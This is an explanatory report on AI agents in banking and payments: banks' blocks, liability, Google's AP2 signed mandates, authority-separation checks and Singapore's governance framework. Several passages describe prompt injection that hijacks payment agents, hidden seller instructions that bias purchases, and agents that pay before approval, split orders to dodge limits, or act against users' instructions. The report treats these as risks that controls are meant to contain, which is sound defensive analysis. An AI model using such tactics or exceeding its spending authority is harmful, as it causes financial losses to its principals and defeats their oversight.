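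A list of approved accounts would have been even more useful against the forged invoice, because the thief's account would not have been on it. But someone other than the agent has to control the list, because it is useless if the agent can add a new account and then pay it.

### Fraud or idle deposits

Bankers give fraud as a main reason for the blocks. In October, Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that major US banks had found unauthorized agents in customers' accounts. Most of these agents had the customer's permission but not the bank's. Some contacted call centers or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether an agent had the customer's permission or had broken in.

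Criminals use software to log in with stolen passwords, and one way banks catch them is by looking for unusual logins. If millions of customers send agents to log in at odd hours from data centers, an unusual login becomes a much less useful warning. Bank of America also worries that customers won't be able to trace money that an agent has moved, and it is working with agent providers to prevent this.

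The evidence that agents acted on their own is weaker. Mills relied on anonymous sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Beliūnas points out that the most alarming claims remain unverified and that the banks had started blocking agents a week before the report.

Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could move spare cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%, according to a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. A household with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year, but it would earn $400 at 4%. Most people never get around to moving the money, but an agent could do it every month.

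JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Albu reports that banks themselves have raised the issue of idle deposits with regulators, which supports critics' view that it matters to them. The economist has a wider concern that losing cheap deposits, which banks use to fund loans, could affect the rest of the financial system.

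Some banks may also profit from controlling access. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that several are building their own AI assistants, and customers who have to use an outside agent at their own risk have a reason to prefer the bank's. Beliūnas writes that banks are negotiating paid access for agents, and that some banks that block agents are helping to design an official connection for Meta's agents.

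A bank can sincerely worry about fraud and also benefit from blocking customers' agents. Allowing only read-only access fits both motives, because it stops an agent from stealing money and from moving it to a better account. Banks have long allowed budgeting programs like Quicken this kind of access.

A better test would be whether a bank lets an agent propose a transfer to the customer's own savings account at another bank, for the customer to approve on a phone. This would satisfy Bank of America's condition that a person approve money leaving an account. The customer would approve only a few transfers a year, so they would be unlikely to stop reading the requests. A bank that refused even this would have trouble justifying its refusal as protection against fraud.

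Agent providers can also argue that customers have a right to choose who helps them with their money. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, and its definition of a consumer includes an agent or representative acting for an individual. Congress had people and companies in mind when it wrote that definition. The right also covers only data, so it supports read-only access much better than letting an agent send wires.

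### Who should pay

If customers bear every loss, banks have little reason to prevent losses. Suppose agents make a million payments a year from accounts at one bank, one payment in 10,000 is wrong, and each error costs $1,500. The losses come to $150,000 a year. The bank could ask customers to confirm any payment to a new account, which would cost it $30,000 a year and prevent $90,000 in losses. This is worth doing, but under the new terms the bank would pay for it and the savings would go to customers. The bank might do it anyway to keep customers happy.

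If the bank bore the losses, it would have a reason to add the check. But customers would have less reason to choose their agents carefully. That choice matters because some models in the Agent Money Benchmark paid repeat charges that others refused. A bank can't easily see which model a customer uses, and it would have to recover losses from agents' mistakes from all its customers, including those who don't use an agent.

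PYMNTS reported that an enforcement attorney from New York argued on a conference panel in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Providers can fix an error for all their customers at once, and bearing the loss would give them a strong reason to improve their models.

But someone would have to establish what the instructions were. The customer with the electrician may have typed $1,200 herself and regretted it later. The panel also discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Signed mandates, such as those in the Agent Payments Protocol, are meant to close that gap. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may also have no provider to recover the loss from.

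Card networks voluntarily promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorized transactions, and merchants' fees help to fund this promise. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests similar private rules for agents, covering developers, merchants and banks. Its members have an interest in such rules, which could let banks avoid stricter laws. But the rules could also make developers contribute to refunds without a new law from Congress.

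Who should bear the loss is less contentious when the customer is a company. The company chooses the agent, decides which credentials to give it and saves money on paperwork, so it makes sense for the company to bear losses from mistakes it could have prevented. This reasoning is weaker for a small business with one owner and one bookkeeper, which has no more expertise than a household but gets none of Regulation E's protections.

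### Regulators and the fine print

Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on agents in October, but that officials also thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorize an agent and who is liable for its errors. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shifted losses from AI agents to customers.

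Regulators may have more influence here than the courts. Under Wells Fargo's May 2026 agreement, customers accept binding arbitration for most disputes and give up the right to bring class actions. Arbitrators' decisions don't bind courts in later cases. Few customers would hire a lawyer over the electrician's $1,080, so courts might not rule on even a common problem for years.

An unenforceable term can still affect customers. A customer whose login a thief has stolen may read that she is responsible for everything her agent does and never ask for a refund. The words "subject to applicable law" protect the bank in court, but she can't tell from them that she may owe only $50. California could ask banks to state plainly which losses they will refund. This would cost the banks little and would not require settling the harder question of prompt injection.

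### Binance's Agent OS

Binance took the opposite approach to access. In August 2026, two months before the theft, it launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade cryptocurrency and use other financial services on a customer's account. The platform has no built-in loss limits and relies on those that users set for their sub-accounts, according to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents. The database lists Agent OS as a hazard because nobody had reported losses from it.

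A sub-account can limit how much a user loses. If a user puts $500 in one and the agent can't borrow or bring in more money, the user can lose only $500, however bad the model is. By contrast, a bank customer who shares a password may be risking everything in the account. But a user who puts $50,000 in the sub-account could lose all of it, even if an agent with permission to trade makes only authorized transactions. Users who already distrust the agent are probably the most likely to set a sensible limit.

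The banks' approach prevents more losses, but it also keeps out useful agents and works only against agents that a bank can detect. A bank could combine the two approaches by offering customers a separate account for an agent, with its own login, a low default limit and the usual refunds for theft. Until banks offer this, a company can do something similar by opening a second account at a bank that permits agents. If the company keeps $20,000 there for routine bills and gives the agent a login for that account only, the agent could not pay the forged $40,000 invoice, provided the account has no overdraft.

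## The Agent Payments Protocol: signed proof of what an agent may buy

A separate bank account caps what an agent can lose, but it doesn't show whether anyone wanted a purchase. When a company's agent pays a furniture seller $1,840, the bank sees an amount and a name, and the seller sees an order, so neither can tell whether the company asked for eight chairs, one chair or a desk. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides that information in mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy or pay. Its designers assume that the model will sometimes be wrong or hijacked, so the companies that sell the goods and handle the money check each purchase with ordinary software.

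### Two mandates, each in two forms

AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires two mandates for each purchase. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it. Each has an open form, which sets limits in advance, and a closed form, which covers one exact purchase. A customer who is present at checkout signs the closed mandates directly. A customer who wants the agent to buy something later signs open mandates, and the agent signs the closed ones once it finds a purchase within the limits.

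Version 0.1 had a Cart Mandate for purchases the customer approved on the spot and an Intent Mandate for purchases made in the customer's absence, though AP2 left support for the latter to a later release. An Intent Mandate could name a product category and state in ordinary language how the agent understood the request. The open Checkout Mandate instead lists sellers, item numbers and quantities. This is less flexible, but a seller's software can check an item number without the language model it would need to check a phrase like "comfortable chairs".

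A digital signature is a code that a computer calculates from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since.

AP2 divides the work among five roles:

| Role | Who might play it | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The company's purchasing agent | Finds the goods and fills in the mandates |
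| Trusted surface | An approval screen on an employee's phone | Shows the employee the terms and gets consent |
| Credential provider | A digital wallet | Checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token |
| Merchant | The seller | Checks the Checkout Mandate and fills the order |
| Merchant payment processor | The seller's card processor | Checks that the token is for this order and processes the payment |

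The approval screen can't use a language model. Sellers, wallets and processors may use one to communicate, but they have to run their checks in ordinary code, so nobody should be able to get a payment from a wallet by persuasion, as Anthropic's staff got discounts from Claudius. One company may play several or all of the roles, which is simpler, but a bug or a thief at that company could then defeat every check at once.

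### Eight chairs for up to $2,000

Suppose an employee asks an agent to buy eight office chairs for up to $2,000 from either of two sellers, Northside and Harbor. The agent looks through both catalogs and drafts the open mandates. The Checkout Mandate names the two sellers, a few acceptable chair models and a quantity of eight. The Payment Mandate sets the $2,000 maximum, names the same sellers and links to the Checkout Mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's secret key. Both also expire, and the sample shoe purchase in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* gives the agent one hour.

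The employee reads the terms on the approval screen and confirms with a fingerprint, and the screen signs the mandates. The employee can then leave. The rest follows the steps in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

1. The agent chooses eight chairs at $230 each from Northside. Northside sends back a signed checkout with the items and the total, $1,840.
2. The agent fills in and signs closed mandates for this checkout. Both contain its hash, a short code calculated from its contents, which would change if anyone altered the order.
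3. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the wallet. The wallet checks the signatures and the limits, then releases a token for this purchase.
4. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to Northside, which checks that the order is the one it signed and that the sellers, items and quantity match.
5. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment.
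6. The agent receives a receipt from Northside with an order number and another from the processor with a payment number.

If a check fails, the agent gets a receipt with an error instead. Here are five purchases it might attempt:

| Purchase | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight listed chairs at $230 from Northside | $1,840 | Passes |
| Eight listed chairs at $260 from Harbor | $2,080 | The wallet refuses because the total is $80 too high |
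| Eight listed chairs at $150 from a third seller | $1,200 | The wallet refuses because the seller is not on the list |
| Four listed chairs at $230 from Northside | $920 | Northside refuses because the mandate is for eight chairs in one order |
| Eight listed stacking chairs at $120 from Northside | $960 | Passes, but the employee wanted desk chairs |

In the last purchase, the employee asked for "office chairs" and meant adjustable ones for people who sit all day. The agent included a stacking chair among the acceptable models, the employee didn't notice it on the approval screen, and the agent bought it because it was the cheapest. Every signature was valid, and the purchase was within every limit. A seller that is unsure about an order can ask the customer to confirm it, but Northside had no reason to doubt this one.

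The mandate may even hurt the company in a dispute, because the employee signed a list that included the stacking chair. A better model would have helped by asking what the chairs were for before drafting the list. A more careful employee would have helped too, though people who approve many such lists will probably start to skim them.

### Repeat orders and drafting errors

After buying from Northside, a hijacked agent might use the same open mandates to buy eight more chairs from Harbor. At $230 a chair, each order is under $2,000, but the company would have spent $3,680 in total. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing the mandates unless the earlier order has failed. However, AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assigns this rule to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model, the part an attacker would hijack. This may be a drafting error. The wallet, the card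 network and the processor can refuse the second order but aren't required to.

AP2 says its limits keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded", but in this example, the limit holds only if somebody counts the orders. AP2 does define a budget that adds up spending over time, for mandates the agent may use repeatedly. A company that wants a single purchase should ask its wallet provider whether the wallet will refuse a second one.

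The specification is still a draft in other ways. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum payment in whole cents, but its example, 100.50, looks like dollars. If the agent's software wrote a $2,000 chair budget as 200,000 cents and the wallet read that number as dollars, the budget would become $200,000. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of the documentation for a related shopping protocol, points out that AP2 also contradicts itself on which signature methods it allows.

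### Receipts as evidence

If the company claims that it never ordered the chairs, whoever handles the dispute can collect the mandates and receipts. Software recalculates the hash of the checkout and checks that both mandates refer to it and that each receipt refers to the right mandate. A card network could compare what the employee approved with what the company is disputing, as AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests. AP2 would also have helped with the Bank-World transfer that Gemini made four minutes before its approval, because an agent must present a mandate to the wallet before it can get a payment token.

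AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records, how to retrieve them or how to decide a dispute. The Checkout Mandate may be available only from the agent or the seller, and either might have an incentive to discard it. A company should therefore keep its own copies somewhere the agent can't change them.

A mandate's value as evidence also depends on whose key signed it. AP2 accepts either the customer's own key or that of an agent provider on a list of trusted companies. A provider's signature shows only that the provider vouches for the employee's consent, so in a dispute over whether the provider's approval screen misled the employee, the provider is vouching for itself. A signature from the employee's own key is better evidence, but the company then has to issue keys and cancel them when people leave.

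### What a valid mandate can't settle

**The employee's authority.** The junior buyer with a $5,000 limit could sign a mandate for $40,000 of furniture, and it would pass the wallet's and the seller's checks. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, argues that sellers can trust an agent's credential only as far as they can trust whoever authorized the agent. If a shell company authorized the agent, the credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody". A company has to check the purchase against its own spending limits before the employee signs, because nobody outside the company knows them.

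AP2 doesn't try to prevent poor choices. If Harbor sells the same chair for $190, buying eight from Northside at $230 wastes $320, but the purchase still passes the protocol's checks. The company depends on the model to choose well.

**Delivery.** Northside's receipt confirms the order, not the arrival of eight chairs. If Northside never ships them, both receipts still record a success.

AP2 aims to give payment networks evidence for assigning liability, but it doesn't assign liability itself. Under US law, a company that authorized its agent usually bears the loss anyway, so a clear mandate may mainly help the bank prove its case. A mandate would also help a customer whose agent tried to pay an electrician $1,200 instead of $120, because the wallet would refuse the payment if she had set the limit correctly.

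These checks also depend on the agent having no other way to pay. An agent that holds a company card number can use it at any seller that doesn't ask for a mandate.

### What security researchers found, and AP2's answer

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested AP2 with prompt injection before version 0.2 came out, and warns that such attacks can bias an agent's choice of product or get it to disclose another user's data. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, also about the first version, identifies forged mandates and manipulated agents as risks. It recommends keeping keys in secure hardware and setting expiry times on mandates.

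AP2's security document assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits in the mandate are supposed to contain the damage. Version 0.2 also requires open mandates to include the agent's key.

Signed mandates protect well against theft but less well against biased choices. A seller that hides instructions in its product descriptions could still win every order within the mandate's limits. If a company bought 1,000 chairs a year and overpaid by $40 on each, it would lose $40,000 even though every check passed. AP2 also limits disclosure by keeping card details away from the shopping agent and showing each company only the parts of a mandate it needs. However, the agent still has the information its user gave it, and a spending limit does not stop it from repeating that information.

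### Separating reasoning from authority

AP2 relies mostly on outside companies to check the agent. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes a similar check inside the organization that deploys the agent. The agent can reason freely, but it can't make payments. It can only submit proposals with fixed fields, such as the amount, recipient and payment route.

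A separate program, with no language model in it, checks the proposal against the company's current policy, the agent's mandate and any approval the proposal needs. The agent must have a registered identity and a named person who answers for it. If every check passes, the program issues a token for that exact proposal. Otherwise it refuses and records a reason. The payment system makes the payment only if the token is genuine, matches the proposal, hasn't expired and hasn't been used. The agent's explanation goes into the record but doesn't affect the decision.

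Such a program could have blocked Bank-World's unapproved payments if it had access to the approval queue. The agent could still pay less than the approved amount if the company's policy allowed it, because the policy sets the maximum and the token covers the exact payment.

Gong and colleagues tested a prototype on 48 scripted cases, 12 in each of four areas of finance, such as lending and trade finance. Thirty-six were attacks, eight were valid requests, and four were payments for services that never arrived. They compared three setups:

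| Setup | Attacks that succeeded, of 36 | Valid requests accepted, of 8 | Undelivered services marked complete, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays directly | 36 | 8 | 4 |
| The software that runs the agent also does the checks | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| A separate program issues single-use tokens | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The middle setup caught excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. It failed against outdated policies, prompt injection and reused requests. It also failed when the recipient or payment route changed after the check. For example, it might approve $1,840 for Northside and then send the money to an account that somebody had substituted. A token tied to the original account prevents this.

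The zero in the table mainly confirms that the software does what Gong and colleagues designed it to do, because they wrote both the prototype and the attacks, and no language model took part. They acknowledge that rates of exactly 0% or 100% are expected when a mechanism is either mandatory or missing. The test also left out stolen keys, collusion and a takeover of the checking program. In the October 2026 theft described earlier, a checking program like this one might have refused the requests that Binance's signing service accepted, unless the hackers had reached it too.

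The design also has drawbacks. If the checking program breaks down, payments stop, so Gong and colleagues want companies to prepare a manual route. Staff may then use that route whenever the program is inconvenient. The program also enforces whatever policy the company gives it, including a bad one. Gong and colleagues accept that a system can make authority enforceable but "cannot make that authority legitimate".

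### FIDO and the competing schemes

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, on April 28, 2026. It released version 0.2 the same day, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the move will keep AP2 independent of any one platform. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) notes that it also helps Google stay deeply embedded in the field. Both can be true, since sellers have more reason to adopt a standard that Google doesn't own.

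Mastercard contributed a companion standard, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says that AP2 standardizes how companies define and communicate a customer's consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes how they prove it. A FIDO working group is drawing on both to write specifications for payments by agents.

More than 60 companies, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, backed AP2 at its launch, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. Their backing shows that they were interested in the protocol, but not that they use it. AP2's FAQ still describes purchases that users fully delegate to agents as a near-future use, and its sample programs use mock payment providers.

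The card networks' schemes are further along, at least in Europe. Birch reports that Visa announced live agent transactions there in July, and Mastercard says all its European card issuers can now use its scheme, Agent Pay. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps sellers tell verified agents from other automated traffic, and Mastercard lets only registered agents pay. Birch welcomes both but points out that registration with a card network doesn't give a seller portable, legally recognized proof of whom the agent represents and what that person or company authorized. The lack of such proof matters most for business purchases, where an employee signs on behalf of someone else.

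OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, about two weeks after AP2. It covers the whole checkout between an agent and a seller, and Stripe's payment token for it works only with one seller and up to a set amount. The token protects the customer's card much as AP2's does, but the protocol doesn't require a signed record of the customer's original limits.

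x402, the protocol for paying for individual web requests, mainly moves money, so it can work alongside AP2, which has a sample program that combines them. On August 9, 2026, the x402 website showed 75.41 million transactions worth $24.24 million over 30 days, or about 32 cents each. Gong and colleagues looked at 1,193 recent transfers that were probably x402 payments and found a median of 10 cents, with one recipient getting about 61% of the payments. The public ledger showed who paid whom and how much, but not whether an agent had made the payment, who had authorized it or whether the buyer received anything. The transaction count is therefore poor evidence of how much agents are really buying.

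No single standard is likely to prevail, according to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026). *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three companies are working to make their protocols compatible. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is developing a service for the companies involved in a payment to register and look up what a customer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The same article reports a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments.

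A shared record would be useful when the agent buys the chairs. If Northside accepted only AP2 and Harbor accepted only Visa's scheme, the company would have to set its $2,000 limit in two systems. Unless those systems shared a running total, the agent could spend $2,000 in each.

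## Singapore's framework for agentic AI: duties of the deploying organization

A signed mandate proves what an employee asked for, but the company still has to decide what its employees and agents may buy and who approves the exceptions. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's government agency for the digital economy, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to guide those decisions. The framework is for any organization that deploys agents, including one that buys them from a supplier.

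Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, launched the framework in Davos on January 22, 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from her ministry (MDDI), calls the framework the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA published version 1.5 on May 20, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on June 5.

Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

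### What IMDA asks of a deployer

The framework has four parts: limiting risk in advance, making people accountable, technical controls and testing, and helping users act responsibly.

IMDA separates what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from how much it decides for itself. To limit risk, a company should consider both before deploying an agent, along with how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. For some tasks, a fixed program is the better choice.

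Dayos, an automation company, used this approach for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. The agent resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. It doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos put "access requests" in the automated group because it considers every action in that group reversible. But as with the salary list, withdrawing access to a file doesn't undo the fact that someone has read it. The access requests it automates are presumably routine, since Dayos keeps the agent away from "permission modifications".

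IMDA recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, and prefers limits in software to limits in a prompt. For example, the company should block tools an agent shouldn't use instead of telling the agent not to use them. Each agent should have its own identity in a central register, and employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

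Terminal 3, a data privacy company, applies this strictly to its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the HR director issues a signed authorization that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps its total payments. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms, and the agent never sees salaries or bank account numbers. By contrast, Stability Solutions, another company in the framework, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible so that they can coordinate its teams. It applies tighter controls only to the agent that talks to outsiders. This is hard to reconcile with least privilege, and the Binance theft shows why an internal tool may need limits too.

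IMDA suggests dividing responsibility for agents among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may reach. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set basic protections and simulate attacks, and users follow the rules and report problems. Contracts with suppliers should cover security, performance and data protection.

IMDA weakens this part of the framework by allowing a company to tie an agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". Of these, only the human user is a person who can answer questions about a missing payment.

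IMDA wants humans to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, before agents take them. It also accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. To detect tired reviewers, it suggests tracking how often they reject or change the agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. But a low rejection rate could mean either careless reviewers or a good agent, so a company would still need to test reviewers by planting forgeries among the proposals.

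A company should test whether the agent completes its task, follows company policy, uses the right tools with the right permissions, and copes with errors. It should repeat the tests, because the agent can behave differently given the same input. The consultancy Knovel tested an internal assistant at the property company CDL using seven accounts and four areas of data. For example, a user with access only to property data would ask indirectly about a hotel's revenue. This is a good way to look for leaks that a connected assistant like Copilot can cause.

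Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. In a trial on applications for social assistance, the agent often included personal details that the application didn't need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated all the information it had been given as required. In another trial, the agent sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot told it to. A better model might avoid both errors, but restricting the agent to a list of permitted websites would prevent the second with any model.

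Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that the government added a starter kit for testing agents in October. Singapore also introduced an accreditation program for outside AI testing firms, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*.

Under the framework, organizations should tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it goes wrong. They should train employees in how agents fail, and give them enough practice to do the work themselves if the agent is unavailable. IMDA also suggests asking users to double-check all information an agent provides, but this is less realistic, because someone who has to do that for 200 orders a day will soon stop.

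### A hotel company's procurement agent

Suppose a Singapore hotel company uses an agent to order linen and kitchen supplies. IMDA leaves the specific choices to the company, and this is one reasonable set:

| Question | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Who sets the spending limit? | The finance director sets $5,000 per order, and the purchasing system enforces it |
| Who approves exceptions? | The head of purchasing or a named deputy. If neither responds, the order waits |
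| What does the company log? | Every order, refusal and approval, in records the agent can't change |
| Who can stop the agent? | The duty manager and the security team can each disable its credential |

An agent could get around the limit by splitting an $18,000 linen order into four orders of $4,500, so the system should also add up orders to the same supplier over, say, a week.

The company should also know what happens when somebody stops the agent. Disabling its credential prevents new orders, but it doesn't cancel a linen order that a supplier has already accepted. The duty manager therefore needs a list of open orders and the authority to call suppliers.

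A capable model would probably stay within the $5,000 limit even if the limit were only in the prompt. But the model can't decide who the deputy is, and it shouldn't be able to raise its own limit.

### An approval needs a name and a record of what the approver saw

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, examine what a company needs to record to show that its agent followed the rules. They reviewed 15 research papers and nine official standards and similar documents, and found that the standards set obligations but don't specify where a running system should check them, while tests of agents mostly measure outcomes. They call this the "governance-to-action closure gap".

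One example is a procurement agent that pauses for approval and records that it was given. The record doesn't show who approved the purchase or what the budget and supplier list looked like at the time, so nobody can establish afterwards whether the purchase was appropriate.

Suppose the hotel company's head of purchasing approves an $18,000 linen order at 10:02, when the linen budget has $20,000 left. At 10:40 another order uses $15,000 of it. At 11:00 the agent sends the linen order and overspends the budget by $13,000. If the log contains only the word "approved", the head of purchasing may get the blame for approving an overspend. A record of the budget at 10:02 would show that the order fit when she approved it. The mistake was that the software didn't check the budget again before the agent sent the order.

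The name matters for a similar reason. If three managers share one approval login, the log can't show which of them approved the order or whether the agent got the password and approved its own request.

Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum record for any action that changes something outside the agent. For the linen order, it might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The identity and authority the agent used | The agent's purchasing account, limited to $5,000 per order |
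| The rule that applied and its result | Version 7 of the spending policy, which requires approval |
| The state of the records | $20,000 left in the budget, and the supplier is on the approved list |
| The exact action | 600 sheet sets at $30 each |
| How the company handled the exception | The head of purchasing approved it at 10:02 |
| The effect outside the company | The purchase order number the supplier received |
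| A link to the full log | A signed reference to the agent's complete run |

They also offer a test for which rules software should enforce before an action. The software must be able to observe the action in time, the rule must be clear enough to apply automatically, and the check must not defeat the purpose of the task. If a rule fails this test, the company may still be able to check from the records whether it was followed. A list of approved suppliers passes easily, but "treat suppliers fairly" fails because people disagree about what it means. The company needs regular human review for that rule instead.

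Stricter limits on an agent's purchases aren't always better. If a hotel's boiler fails at night and the only supplier with the part isn't on the approved list, blocking the purchase leaves the guests without hot water. The company needs a process for exceptions, with a person who can approve the purchase and a record of the reason.

The paper reports no new experiment, and the procurement case is hypothetical. Koch and Wellbrock predict that complete records will make disputes cheaper to resolve, but they haven't tested this. Their argument doesn't depend on the prediction, because a log that omits the approver's name can't show who approved the order, however good the model is.

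### Rules for banks and high-risk uses

Some deployers also face stricter rules than IMDA's advice.

| Rule | Who it applies to | Start date | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of "high-risk" AI | August 2, 2026 in the original Act, with a delay proposed | Yes, if the use is high-risk |
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Banks | In effect | A bank shouldn't assume so |
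| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | All financial institutions | October 2027 and October 2028 | Yes, because they cover all forms of AI |

Article 26 is the only one of the three that is legislation. It requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties apply only when a company uses the AI for a high-risk purpose, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. They probably wouldn't apply to an agent that orders linen, even if it could spend far more money.

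The Act, passed in 2024, set these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring. A deployer should check the amended text before relying on either date.

US supervisors have long expected banks to manage "model risk", the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. According to *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), SR 26-2 has replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on the subject, but keeps the principle that banks must manage risk across models that interact. Such guidance is mainly about whether a model's outputs are sound. An agent with a sound model can still hold a credential it shouldn't have, so a bank that only validates the model misses much of the risk.

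Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on managing AI risk on October 7, 2026. They make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risks, with clear accountabilities, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Institutions are also accountable for AI that outside companies develop, operate or provide (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). A bank would therefore be accountable to MAS for its procurement agent even if another company supplied it.

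The expectations on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle start in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Banks may therefore run agents for nearly two years before the life-cycle expectations apply. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance.

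In July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and the financial industry were developing a framework of safeguards for AI agents (Lim, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, 2026). Agents in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before they carry out a task (CNA, *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services*, 2026). In June, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had called for tighter controls and warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" (The Business Times, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026).

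### Accountability can stay behind when the work moves

IMDA and MAS hold the deployer responsible even when an outside company's agent does the work. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) explain in *Redrawing the AI Map* why this causes difficulties. Agents make it cheap to combine services from different companies. A hotel's agent might use one company to find suppliers, another to read contracts and a third to check invoices. Economists would normally expect the hotel to do less itself as buying these services gets cheaper.

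Hydari and Muzaffar argue that the work can move more easily than the responsibility. They distinguish the interface boundary, where a user starts a task and software routes it, from the accountability boundary, where somebody reviews the result, signs it off and can defend it later. How far a company can outsource depends on two things:

- **The cost of checking the result.** Anyone can compare an extracted invoice total with the invoice. It takes an expert to tell whether a legal opinion is sound.
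- **Whether responsibility can move with the work.** A supplier can agree to pay for data-entry errors, but an auditor can't hand over responsibility for a signed audit to a software company.

A company can buy a service as a component when it can easily check the work and transfer responsibility for it. Otherwise, it needs to keep the evidence, review and sign-off together. Many tasks can be split. For example, a hotel could let an outside agent compare quotes but decide for itself whether to sign a three-year contract.

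This theory is supported by examples from areas such as auditing, medicine and procurement, not by data on companies' choices. It doesn't refute the Singapore framework, since IMDA agrees that the deployer stays accountable. But the deployer may be accountable for steps it can't see. In such cases, IMDA advises deployers to demand more information and better logs, or to give the agent less to do. The drug company MSD takes the second approach by keeping each supplier's agent inside that supplier's software by default. This gives up some of the convenience of combining services, which is often the reason for having an agent.

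Hydari and Muzaffar's idea of "rule debt" points to a clearer weakness in the framework. Companies used to build many of their rules into software that recorded who changed them. With agents, employees can create a rule by typing an instruction. Suppose company policy requires three quotes for orders over $3,000. A chef tells the agent to skip this for the usual fish supplier, and a housekeeper does the same for linen. After a year there may be 50 such instructions with no owners, tests or version history, some of which contradict the policy. Someone eventually has to find them all and decide which to keep.

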